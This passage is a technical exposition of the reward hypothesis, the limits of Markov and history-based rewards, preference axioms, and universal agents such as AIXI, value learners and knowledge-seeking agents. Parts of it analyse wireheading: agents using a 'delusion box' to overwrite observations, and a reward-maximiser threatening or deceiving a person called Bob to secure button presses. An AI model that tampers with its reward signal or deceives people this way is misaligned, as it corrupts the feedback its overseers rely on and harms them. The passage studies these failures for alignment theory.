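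For each form, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no Markov reward function. In a two-room version of their central example, Bob walks back and forth between the rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. The state records only which room he is in. Alice wants him to press a different colour in each room but doesn't care which room gets which colour.

Let r₁(red) be the reward for pressing red in the first room, and so on. The values of the two acceptable policies over one round trip are

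V(red, blue) = r₁(red) + r₂(blue)

V(blue, red) = r₁(blue) + r₂(red)

Together they contain each of the four rewards once. So do the values of the two unacceptable policies, red in both rooms and blue in both rooms. Whatever numbers Alice chooses, therefore,

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue)

The two acceptable policies cannot both get more reward than the two unacceptable ones if each pair has the same total reward. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies every reward in the second room by the same factor.

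Rewards can express some additional tasks under a looser standard. Suppose Alice also accepts red in both rooms and objects only to blue in both. If the three acceptable policies must have equal values, the equation implies that the fourth has that value too. But if each acceptable policy only needs a higher value than the unacceptable one, Alice can give a reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue. Red in both rooms then receives a total of 2, each mixed policy receives 1, and blue in both rooms receives 0.

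Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that has to go all the way round an obstacle, either clockwise or anticlockwise. If both directions are optimal, a step in either direction is optimal on every square. A robot that steps back and forth between two squares forever therefore takes only optimal steps, and it receives as much reward as one that completes the circuit.

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, with each state's reward weighted by how often the policy visits that state and later visits discounted. The procedure computes these weights for each acceptable policy and for its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. It then treats the rewards as unknowns and requires all acceptable policies to have the same value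 and every unacceptable neighbour to fall short of it by at least a margin ε. Finding the largest possible ε is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The solution is a reward function for the task if the largest ε is above zero; otherwise, no such function exists.

In the two rooms, the conditions are

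V(red, red) + ε ≤ V(red, blue)

V(blue, blue) + ε ≤ V(red, blue)

V(red, blue) = V(blue, red)

Adding the first two conditions gives V(red, red) + V(blue, blue) + 2ε ≤ V(red, blue) + V(blue, red). By the third condition, V(red, red) + V(blue, blue) = V(red, blue) + V(blue, red), so ε cannot be above zero and the procedure reports failure.

The procedure is fast only if rewards can be any number. If Alice has to choose them from a fixed, finite list, the problem becomes NP-hard, which probably rules out a fast method. She also needs to know which environment Bob will act in, because a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. This last difficulty doesn't affect Υ, because each environment it covers includes its own rewards.

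To see how common the failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not limited to contrived cases, although a random set of policies doesn't much resemble a goal anybody would have.

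Their last experiment used a small grid with a fire and a goal, where the agent slips sideways 35 per cent of the time. Alice accepts only two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. A model-free learner quickly found one of them when given a reward function from the procedure. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and settled on slightly different behaviour. But Alice had to know the right policies before she could compute the better reward. Bowling and colleagues raise this as a general objection to defining goals by behaviour, because intelligence then has little role beyond carrying out a policy that somebody has already specified.

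### Rewards that depend on the whole history

In Hutter's framework, the next reward can depend on the entire history, which removes most of these failures. Alice can give Bob a reward of 1 in the second room whenever he presses a different button from the one he pressed in the first. Acceptable policies then earn 1 per round trip, and unacceptable ones earn nothing. The robot can receive a reward for every step it takes in the same direction as its previous step.

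A reward signal still cannot express a goal about what an agent would do in situations that never arise. Suppose Alice cares which button Bob would press in a room that he never enters. Two policies that differ only in that room produce identical histories, so no reward can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases because they hold that a goal should concern what happens. Υ also does not reflect the difference, because it depends only on what happens.

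However, whatever issues rewards that depend on history must keep a record of what has happened, and the number of possible histories grows so fast that a learner seldom sees the same one twice. In Υ, the extra memory may also lengthen the environment's program, which would reduce the goal's weight.

Other ways of stating goals also have gaps. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares, among others, Markov rewards, average reward per step over an endless run, and temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "eventually reach the exit". Each of these three fails to express some ranking of policies that another can. Average reward is unaffected by anything that happens only once. In a deterministic environment, each deterministic policy either satisfies a temporal logic condition or doesn't, so temporal logic cannot put three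 such policies in strict order. A Markov reward can count one-time events and rank three policies, but it cannot express some other rankings that temporal logic can.

### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues ask what conditions a goal must meet for a reward to express it. They define a goal as a preference over histories of observations and actions, without reference to any particular environment. Since chance may affect what happens, the preference must compare lotteries over histories. A ≿ B means lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, and A ∼ B means they are equally good. The mixture pA + (1 − p)C runs A with probability p and otherwise runs C. The lottery t·A is A with one extra step t, consisting of an observation and an action, added to the start of each history.

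| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≿ B or B ≿ A | The goal ranks any two lotteries, possibly as equal |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | The ranking has no cycles |
| Independence | A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for 0 < p < 1 | Adding the same chance of C to both sides does not change their order |
| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B for some p from 0 to 1 | Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle |
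| Temporal γ-indifference | [1/(1 + γ(t))] t·A + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ∼ [1/(1 + γ(t))] t·B + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A | The step t multiplies all later differences in worth by one factor, γ(t), between 0 and 1 |

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A preference satisfies them exactly when some utility function u gives every history a worth such that one lottery is at least as good as another whenever its expected worth is at least as high. If rewards may depend on the whole history, this is already enough for the reward hypothesis. The reward for a step t after history h can simply be the change in worth:

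r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the worth of the whole history minus the worth of the empty history. If the worth rises from 0 to 0.5 and then falls to 0.4, the rewards are 0.5 and −0.1.

The fifth axiom is easier to read in terms of u:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

An early step can shrink the difference between two continuations but cannot reverse it. Alice's two-room task breaks this axiom because the better choice in the second room, red or blue, is the color not chosen in the first. A single difference between "blue in the second room" and "red in the second room" cannot be positive after red and negative after blue when the factor γ(t) is never negative.

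The main theorem of Bowling and colleagues is that a goal satisfies all five axioms exactly when

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

with the worth of the empty history set to zero. The worth of a history is then the reward for its first step plus the discounted worth of the rest, and each reward depends on a single step. The goal itself determines the discount factor. It is 1 after a step that leaves later events as important as before, and 0 after a step that makes everything later irrelevant. An efficient algorithm constructs both r and γ from the preferences.

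The theorem applies whether the agent can work out the reward from what it observes or a designer who sees more than the agent sends the reward separately. Hutter's framework allows both cases because reward is a separate part of the percept.

### A restriction that Υ adds

Rewards equal to changes in worth have to be negative whenever things get worse. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) illustrates this with a runner who trains for a marathon and rewards each improvement on the previous day's time. Without an equal penalty for slower days, the runner earns the most reward by slowing down and speeding up again forever. Gaining and losing five minutes on alternate days earns a reward for five minutes of improvement every second day without end, while steadily cutting half an hour earns a reward for only thirty minutes in total.

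Υ does not allow negative rewards, which excludes some goals that satisfy all five axioms. One example is the goal of never opening a certain valve, where opening it is equally bad whenever it happens. A reward function that allows negative values can express this goal with a reward of −1 when the agent opens the valve, 0 at every other step, and a discount factor of 0 after the valve opens.

A reward function without negative numbers cannot do the same. If it could, an agent that opened the valve would end with the same total, x, whenever it opened it. An agent that still has the valve shut after k steps can have received at most x so far, because it could open the valve at the next step and later rewards cannot reduce its total. This holds for every k, so an agent that never opens the valve also ends with at most x, and the rewards do not favour it. A tester could give a reward of 1 at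 step 1,000 if the valve is still shut, but nothing would then discourage the agent from opening it at step 1,001.

### Goals that break the axioms

Few people dispute transitivity, since cyclic preferences give no coherent direction. Each of the other axioms excludes goals a person might have.

Completeness excludes goals with incomparable parts. Bowling and colleagues give the philosopher Ruth Chang's example of justice and mercy, where having no preference differs from finding the two equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly more just outcome would be better than the merciful one, but many people would still hesitate to choose between them. A reward function gives every history a number, which makes every pair of histories comparable. It may agree with all the comparisons a person is willing to make, but it will add others.

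Continuity rules out absolute priorities. Suppose a delivery robot must put safety first and may consider speed only to break ties. Let A be ten deliveries without an accident, B four deliveries without an accident, and C an accident. A is better than B, but any gamble between A and C with even the slightest chance of C is worse than B, so no gamble between them is exactly as good as B. A large penalty approximates the priority. If the penalty for an accident equals the reward for a million deliveries, the robot will accept a risk of only about six in a million to deliver six more parcels.

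The independence axiom rules out goals that limit an average. Suppose a robot should make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its expected harm at or below 1, and any plan within this limit is better than any plan that exceeds it. The robot can drive slowly, drive fast, stay parked, or toss a coin to choose between two of these.

| Plan | Expected deliveries | Expected harm | Within the limit |
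|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Fast | 10 | 2 | No |
| Slow or parked | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Fast or parked | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Fast or slow | 7 | 1 | Yes |

Driving slowly is better than driving fast, because only the slow plan is within the limit. If each plan is replaced with a coin toss between that plan and staying parked, independence requires the coin toss with slow driving to remain better. But both coin tosses are within the limit, and the one with fast driving is now better because it makes five deliveries on average instead of two.

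Adding a penalty for harm does not solve the problem. Suppose the robot's reward is its number of deliveries minus 3 for each unit of harm. Driving slowly then earns 4, driving fast earns 10 − 6 = 4, and tossing a coin to choose between them also earns 4, so the reward does not favor the coin toss, which is the best plan within the limit. With a smaller penalty, always driving fast earns the most, and with a larger one, always driving slowly does. Bowling and colleagues cite a more general result by Csaba Szepesvári that converting a goal with such a limit into a single reward is usually impossible.

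Making the reward depend on the whole history does not help either, because the limit applies to the average harm over all possible runs, and a single run contains no record of the harm the robot would have done if the coin had landed the other way. If the limit were instead on actual harm, so that no run may cause more than one unit, the history would show whether the robot had kept to the limit, and the reward could depend on that.

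Goals that penalise risk also break independence. Suppose a plan's score is its mean reward minus three times the variance, which measures how widely the reward spreads around its mean. A guaranteed reward of 2 then scores higher than a guaranteed reward of 1. If each is mixed equally with another guaranteed reward of 1, the order reverses again, because the first mixture has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75, while the second is still a guaranteed 1 and scores 1.

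Bowling and colleagues discuss a related case in which an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty on variance is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received. They attribute this failure to the fifth axiom. A reward that depends on the first result makes the right policy optimal, but it does not reproduce the whole ranking, because the ranking also violates independence.

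*The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that no single Markov reward can express goals that have several objectives or avoid risk. It treats these goals as refutations of the hypothesis because they are natural and easy to describe. Bowling and colleagues treat the same kinds of goal as falling outside the conditions they state for it. The two works agree on the mathematics but differ over whether a preference that violates the independence axiom is a proper goal or a confused one.

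### The case for a single number

The usual defence of independence is that a possibility common to both options should not affect the choice between them. In Bowling and colleagues' example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a toss of an identical coin that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

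This argument is strong when applied to the delivery robot. Fast driving does two units of harm whenever it occurs. A chance that the robot stays parked lowers the average harm, but it doesn't make a fast trip any safer for people in the street. Someone who cares about harm for its own sake has little reason to accept fast driving just because the average is lower.

Limits on averages make more sense when there are many robots. A city that licenses 1,000 robots may want total harm to stay below 1,000 units, and it can meet that limit by letting half of them drive fast. But the total is then an actual outcome, so a reward for the whole fleet can depend on it without violating independence.

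A second defence addresses the objection that people violate the axioms, as psychologists have often documented. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone who pursues it. A person who makes inconsistent choices about money may still have a coherent goal and be bad at achieving it.

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) consider whether living things fit the axioms. They concede that having many needs does not in itself violate the axioms, because a fixed formula can combine them. For example, suppose an animal's hunger is 3, its thirst is 4, and its overall need is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 5. A drink that lowers thirst by 1 reduces the overall need by 0.76, and a meal that lowers hunger by 1 reduces it by 0.53. If reward is the reduction in overall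 need, the animal should drink first. If the importance of each need changes with circumstances, the state can include those circumstances.

In their view, a single number cannot represent a need that works as a limit. Body temperature and acidity have lethal bounds, so an animal may have to gather food while keeping its risk of death below a set level. This goal has the same form as the robot's and violates independence in the same way. The best policy within the limit may be to forage with probability one half, whereas a goal based on expected reward always has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness.

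The objection depends on the animal having a limit on how much risk it will accept. If the animal instead weighs food against the probability of dying, its preferences satisfy independence, and a reward function can penalise death like any other event in the history. Hamidi and Deacon also cite findings that individual dopamine neurons, which many researchers believe signal reward, respond to different features of an outcome. But a brain could use many signals to pursue one overall quantity, so these findings do not establish what form an animal's goals take.

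Their other objection is to completeness. They regard persistence through reproduction as the final goal of living things, and argue that nobody can rank the ways in which evolution has achieved it. Grass and grasshoppers both survive, for example, and neither is the better solution. This is persuasive as a description of evolution, but completeness concerns how one agent ranks its own possible histories. A grasshopper can have a complete ranking of its own histories without comparing itself to grass.

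Goals can also be defined without a reward function. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, define them as preferences over probability distributions of experience. For example, someone walking to a park may treat all routes as equivalent, or may separate those that pass a café from those that don't, depending on whether they also want coffee. A limit on expected harm fits this definition easily, since it is a condition on a distribution. Such a limit would be harder to use in a test like Υ, because a tester who watches one run cannot tell whether the agent met it.

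### "Reward is enough"

Even if every goal could be expressed as a reward, an agent might not need much intelligence to pursue one. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Sutton and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward, and that a simple reward in a rich environment is enough to produce them.

"Reward is enough" acknowledges that a tailor-made reward can produce any behaviour, for instance by rewarding an agent for each grammatical sentence. It argues that abilities also arise when the reward has nothing to do with them. An agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects may have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually run a company. The paper's main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win at Go and −1 for a loss. It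 developed new openings and a sense of when to play safe, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

"Reward is enough" bases its argument about learning on the agent's limited capacity. Some knowledge has to be innate, because a newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it can learn anything. But an early human could be born in the Arctic or in Africa, become a hunter or a farmer, and live through war or locusts. No brain can hold the knowledge needed for all these possible lives, so an agent can earn a high reward only by learning what its own life demands.

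This argument links reward to learning, which Υ does not. Υ sets no limit on the size of an agent, so even a vast look-up table can score highly. Silver and colleagues define agents as limited, which rules out such a table. They also replace Υ's average over all computable environments with one reward in one complex world, and describe universal frameworks as theoretical and incomputable.

Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that agents that learn by trial and error will acquire these abilities in practice. They don't guarantee how fast this would happen, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. AIXI's "good enough effect" is an example of such a failure.

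TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that its authors repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The complaint is partly fair, because if a good agent is one that collects a lot of reward, and the environment gives a lot of reward only to agents with certain abilities, then a good agent has those abilities by definition. It is still possible to test whether the natural world requires all of those abilities for almost any reward, and whether learning can produce them.

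In a conversation with Sutton on the website AIhub, Stephen Hanson asked whether a furnace that keeps a room warm counts as maximising reward. If it does, maximising reward is not enough for intelligence, and the complexity of the environment must explain most of it. Silver and colleagues largely accept this. In their example, a squirrel needs planning and memory because nuts, weather and rivals make it hard to avoid hunger.

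In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) traces the hypothesis to two older ideas: the economic model of a person who only maximises gain, and the radical behaviourism of mid-century psychology. Silver and colleagues had already distinguished their view from behaviourism, arguing that a reinforcement learner can build and use an internal state. The comparison with economics is harder to dismiss because the reward hypothesis depends on von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which are part of economic theory.

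*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against relying on a single number as the reward, and *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* answers the charge that the first paper attacks a position nobody holds. Silver and colleagues define reward as a scalar and regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases. They say correctly that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but it cannot represent the robot's limit on expected harm. This limitation matters less for their hypothesis than for Sutton's, because an agent might develop every ability while collecting pebbles even if some goals cannot be expressed as a reward. Giving that agent the goal people want is a separate problem, and a more important one for safety.

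Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, points out that the paper's list omits the ability to design reinforcement-learning agents. Humans have this ability, so a machine with general intelligence should have it too. Showing that agents can learn chess is then not enough, because they should also be able to design agents that learn chess, agents that design those agents, and so on, so checking abilities one at a time would never finish. An environment could instead reward an agent for the quality of the agents it designs, but that requires a way to measure their quality, and Υ, which would work in principle, is uncomputable.

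Satinder Singh and Doina Precup wrote "Reward is enough" with two others, and also worked on the 2021 study of Alice and Bob, which found limits to what Markov rewards can express. The positions are compatible because "Reward is enough" concerns what follows from pursuing a reward, while the 2021 study concerns which tasks a reward can convey. Course slides from McGill University in 2025 describe "Reward is enough" as a thought experiment about whether pursuing reward could serve as a single formulation of the whole problem of intelligence.

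Other researchers have moved away from defining goals in terms of reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that researchers should relax, along with the assumption that learning means finding a solution. The paper still treats reward-maximising agents as an important special case. Abel and Ho compare a reward function to a sentence and the preference it expresses to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing until one knows how rewards combine and which policies the total favours. Constraints, strict priorities and "good enough" thresholds can all express preferences that Markov rewards cannot, according to their comparison of ways to state goals. Markov rewards have the practical advantage that efficient planning and learning methods already exist for them.

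## Universal agents that maximise something other than reward

AIXI learns by reweighting its candidate environments, and this step treats a reward like any other part of a percept. Only the choice of action needs a number to maximise. A designer can therefore keep the learning and replace the sum of rewards with a utility function u, a rule that assigns a worth to whole histories:

V_u(π) = Σ_h ξ(h | π) · u(h)

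Here ξ(h | π) is the probability that policy π produces the history h, averaged over all candidate environments by weight. The agent follows the policy with the highest V_u. Anja Heinisch (2012), in *Universal agents and utility functions*, makes this substitution and points out that AIXI is the special case in which u(h) = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

In the coin game, u could count the rounds in which the player's guess matches the number of heads it sees. The player then knows from the start that it should guess right, and would go on playing well if nobody paid it, whereas AIXI has to learn from the payments whether right or wrong guesses win. The player still has to learn how the coins fall, by the same rule as before. After tosses of 2, 2 and 1 heads, it gives biased coins a weight of 0.51 and guesses "two".

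In exchange, the designer must supply the whole of u before the first step, including its values for situations nobody has foreseen. With three guesses and three possible results, ten rounds of the coin game allow about 3.5 billion histories, so the designer has to write u as a general rule instead of listing a value for each history. Heinisch calls this a strictly harder problem than specifying rewards, but also a strictly safer approach. An agent rewarded whenever a man called Bob pushes a button, for example, may do best by threatening or deceiving Bob. But the approach is safer only if u is well chosen. If u counted how often the agent sees Bob push the button, the agent would have the same motive to threaten or deceive him.

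A history also contains only what the agent sees and does. If the coins fall behind a screen, no rule can count the correct guesses from the history alone. A reply in the online discussion *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* makes the general objection that preferences concern states of the world, which an agent usually cannot observe completely.

### Learning the utility function

Daniel Dewey's value learners, proposed in 2011, begin with weights for many possible utility functions and learn which one is right. The value of a policy is

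V(π) = Σ_h ξ(h | π) · Σ_u P(u | h) · u(h)

where P(u | h) is the weight of the utility function u after the history h. *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that delivers a sandwich. Suppose the customer is equally likely to be at home or at the office, a delivery to the right place is worth 1, and asking where the customer is costs 0.1. Without asking, the drone can expect 0.5. If it asks first, it can expect 0.9.

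The drone reaches the second figure only if it judges each future by the weights it will have in that future. If it used its present weights instead, a delivery to either place would be worth 0.5 whatever the customer answered, so asking would seem to waste 0.1.

Judging actions by future weights might tempt an agent to bring about convenient ones. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 at home but only 0.6 at the office, because the office is further away. Leaving out the cost of asking, an honest question is worth 0.8. A drone that took every answer at face value could expect 1 by prompting the customer to say "at home". A sound P prevents this, because the history h includes the prompt. An answer that the drone itself produced is no evidence of where the customer is, so the weights stay at one half and prompting is worth only 0.5. In general, P should satisfy

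Σₒ ξ(o | h, a) · P(u | h, a, o) = P(u | h)

for every action a. The agent can then expect an action to make its weights more decisive, but not to move them in a direction it has chosen.

*Value learners and wireheading* adds that the updates are an abstract process, not a physical one, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting a memory cell. Heinisch describes an agent without this protection. A screen displays its current utility function, and the agent judges every plan by whatever function the screen will show at the end. If somebody offers to make the screen show a function that assigns full utility to every history, on condition that the agent never does anything useful again, the agent accepts. A value learner would treat the new display as another observation and could take its cause into account.

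The weak point is P, because the designers must decide in advance what counts as evidence of the right utility function, and how strongly. If P treats prompted answers as honest, the agent again has a motive to prompt them. Experience cannot correct this mistake, because the agent uses P to interpret its experience.

### Utility that depends on the unseen world

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) addresses the objection about unobserved states. Until some step M, the agent pursues a training utility that makes it explore and learn a single model q of its environment, chosen for being both short and a good fit to the history. From then on its utility is

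u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where z runs over the possible sequences of the model's hidden states. The designer cannot write u_q beforehand without knowing what the model will look like. The designer instead writes a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and an algorithm looks for the parts of the model that match it.

Hibbard works this out for an environment of three switches, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. Switch s turns on if exactly one of r and v was on, and otherwise turns off, but 1 per cent of the time it does the opposite. The agent sees s and v but not r. It gets a utility of 1 whenever one of its actions matches r, "the environment variable that is not observed". It also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite what it sees.

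While no exception occurs, the two visible switches usually run through a cycle of seven steps. Two switches have only four combinations, so a model that explains the cycle needs a third switch, and the specification matches that third switch. An agent that leaves its observations alone can match r every time, because r equals the s it saw one step earlier. If the agent overwrites its observations for one step, its chance of a match at the next step falls to 0.99. If it overwrites them permanently, the exceptions it misses accumulate and its chance falls towards 0.5. Hibbard proves that the agent will not use the box.

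The proof assumes that the specification matches exactly one part of the model, but it could match none or several. Hibbard distinguishes environments that designers know completely, such as chess, from those they know partly, such as the physical world, and those they don't know at all. In chess, designers can write the utility function directly. In a wholly unknown environment, they can't define utility in terms of a model, although Hibbard argues that every other way of defining it also has problems there. For the physical world, they need an algorithm that recognises a person's health in a model the agent has built. Hibbard assumes such an algorithm without describing it.

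Alex Mennen, in *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), keeps all the candidate programs instead of choosing one model. Everything that happens depends on the program q that runs the world and on the agent's actions, so Mennen defines the utility U on those:

V(π) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · U(q, a₁a₂a₃…)

The actions are those π takes when it interacts with q, and once the agent has some experience, the sum includes only programs that reproduce its history. In the coin game behind a screen, U can equal the number of right guesses if the program simulates the coins and zero if the program draws lots instead, even though the player's percepts are the same in both cases. U can also assign no value to wins that only a delusion box reports.

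Heinisch replied that a utility function over histories can produce the same choices if u(h) is set to the average of U over the programs that fit h, weighted by their posteriors. That is correct, but few designers could write down such an average directly. Heinisch's more damaging reply was that U can identify bad combinations of program and actions only if it can recognise a delusion box in any program, just as it must find the coins in any program's memory. Mennen answered that the agent already considers both the honest program and the one that imitates it. This explains how the agent deals with its uncertainty, but not how anybody would write U.

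Mennen's method also requires the real world to be among the programs. If it is not, the agent never applies U to the real world, only to programs that predict its observations well. Such a program can match every observation so far but still misrepresent what U is supposed to measure.

Mennen noticed another difficulty that affects any agent with an unlimited future. Suppose the agent can press a button once. Pressing it at step n gives a utility of 1 − 1/n, and never pressing it gives 0. At every step, waiting one more step is better, so no policy is best, and the agent waits forever and gets 0. Mennen suggests either requiring that the utilities of action sequences converge as the sequences agree for more steps, or accepting a policy whose value is within some small ε of the highest value that any policy can approach.

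### Orseau's class of universal agents

Orseau's general class includes many agents that differ only in what they pursue. As Ring and Orseau set it out, each agent has a prior ρ over environments, a utility function u that it applies to the history at every step, and a horizon function w(t, k), which is the weight that an agent at step t gives to utility at step k. The agent maximises the expected sum of w(t, k) · u(hₖ), where hₖ is the history up to step k. The four agents that they test with the delusion box are

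| Agent | Utility u(hₖ) | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 on reaching the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each with half the weight of the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its latest input, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(hₖ) | Only the step m steps ahead |

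All four agents learn about their environments in the same way. Because u depends only on the history, all except the knowledge-seeking agent are vulnerable to the delusion box. If the environments are deterministic, ρ(hₖ) is the total prior weight of the environments that the history has not ruled out, so the knowledge-seeking agent's utility rises as it rules out more of them.

### Knowledge as the goal

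Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, introduced this agent as one that needs no teacher. *AIXIjs* (2017), which documents a software demonstration of universal agents, calls knowledge an objective quantity once somebody has chosen the class of environments and the prior. A later version of the agent measures knowledge by entropy, which is the uncertainty in its weights, counted in bits:

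Ent(w) = −Σ_ν w(ν) · log₂ w(ν)

The information gain from a percept is the entropy of the weights before it minus the entropy afterwards. The agent's utility is its expected information gain, which for a single step is

Σ_ν w(ν | h) Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · log₂ [ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)]

The fraction is also the factor by which a percept e changes the weight of the environment ν in AIXI's updating rule. An action is therefore valuable if the agent expects the percepts that follow to change its weights a great deal, which makes learning an end in itself.

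In the coin game, the player starts with weights of 0.8 on fair coins and 0.2 on biased ones, an entropy of 0.72 bits. Watching one toss has an expected gain of 0.09 bits. Some results make the player less certain, as two heads would by raising the entropy to 0.96 bits, but the expected gain is never negative. If the player also gives equal weight to a rule that rewards right guesses and one that rewards wrong guesses, the first payment it sees provides one bit of information, and after that it has no interest in whether it wins.

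An earlier version, the entropy-seeking agent, prefers the percepts it finds hardest to predict. Its utility for the next step is the expected value of −log₂ ξ(e | h, a). In deterministic environments this equals information gain, because the agent is uncertain only about which environment it is in. In stochastic environments the two differ. Suppose the player can watch either the coins or a display that shows a random digit from 0 to 9, and that every candidate environment gives each digit a probability of one tenth.

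| What the agent watches | Entropy of the percept | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| One toss of the coins | 1.51 bits | 0.09 bits |
| One random digit | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |

The entropy-seeking agent watches the digits forever and learns nothing, while the information-seeking agent watches the coins. Of the 1.51 bits of entropy in a toss, 1.42 would remain even if the agent knew which coins it had, so only 0.09 count as information. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that the information-seeking agent does not treat noise as information.

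Orseau proved the original agent asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, which means that, by its own standard, it comes to do as well as a version of itself that plans with the true environment. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents both achieve this in every deterministic computable environment. Leike explains that a knowledge-seeking agent has no reward to lose by exploring, so it eventually learns the value of actions it does not take, while AIXI is only sure to learn the value of its own policy. A knowledge-seeking agent enters the corridor that AIXI stops exploring, even though its steps bring no reward, as long as the agent gives weight to different accounts of what happens there.

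Orseau and colleagues also show that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. A trapped agent has little left to learn, so its goal gives it a reason to be cautious. Reward maximisers that must explore everything lack this protection. But a knowledge-seeking agent can avoid only the traps it expects, given the weights it assigns to possible environments.

In the 2013 MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau suspects that knowledge is the only non-trivial goal that an agent cannot fake, with a delusion box or otherwise.

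The drawback is that nobody can direct the agent towards useful knowledge, because a bit about the arrangement of pebbles on a beach counts as much as a bit about the cause of a disease. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which Leike describes, makes reward the goal again and uses information gain to add the exploration that AIXI neglects. Whenever the agent could expect to gain more than a threshold amount of information, it explores for a while, and otherwise it takes AIXI's action. The threshold shrinks towards zero over time.

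### Histories that break off

Environments that can end cause trouble for all these agents. Leike gives an example with two equally likely environments. Action α has a 0.1 probability of producing a percept, which is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. Action β has a 0.5 probability of producing the percept 0 in either environment. If the action produces no percept, the environment ends. Only α can reveal which environment the agent is in. The entropy-seeking agent still prefers β, which it values at 0.5 against 0.43 for α, because leaving out the probability that the environment ends distorts its sums.

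Universal agents cannot leave such hypotheses out, because some programs print a few percepts and then compute forever without printing another, and no algorithm can identify all of these programs. The probabilities such a hypothesis gives to the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. If it gives 0.5 to one percept and 0.3 to the only other, 0.2 is missing. An agent that maximises a sum of rewards has a convenient default, since percepts that never arrive add nothing to the sum. A general utility function has no such default, so somebody has to decide what a history that breaks off is worth.

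*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares two interpretations of the missing probability. In the first, it is the chance that the interaction ends, which earlier work calls the agent's death, and the designer must assign utilities to finite histories as well as infinite ones. In the second, the hypothesis merely fails to make a prediction. The agent then knows nothing about how to divide the missing probability among the possible continuations, so it considers every division. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate this case with the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility among these divisions.

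In their example, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a chance of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t counts for 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is worth

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

With action 2, the agent receives the reward at step t only if the interaction has survived t risks, which has a probability of 2^(−t). Always taking action 2 is therefore worth

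2 · (1/2 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/4 + 1/8 · 1/8 + …) = 2 · 1/3 = 2/3

The safe policy is better. But an agent that ignored the chance of termination, by rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, would value the risky policy at

2 · (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2

and would choose it.

The two readings can be compared by counting each missing step as a reward of d. The risky policy is then worth 2/3 + 2d/3, which is better than the safe one whenever d is above 1/2. If death is followed by nothing, d is 0 and the risky policy is worth 2/3. Under the pessimistic reading of ignorance, d is the lowest possible reward, which is 1 in this example because the only rewards are 1 and 2. The risky policy is then worth 4/3. Pessimism about the unknown therefore favours the risk, because even the worst case gives a reward of 1 at each missing step.

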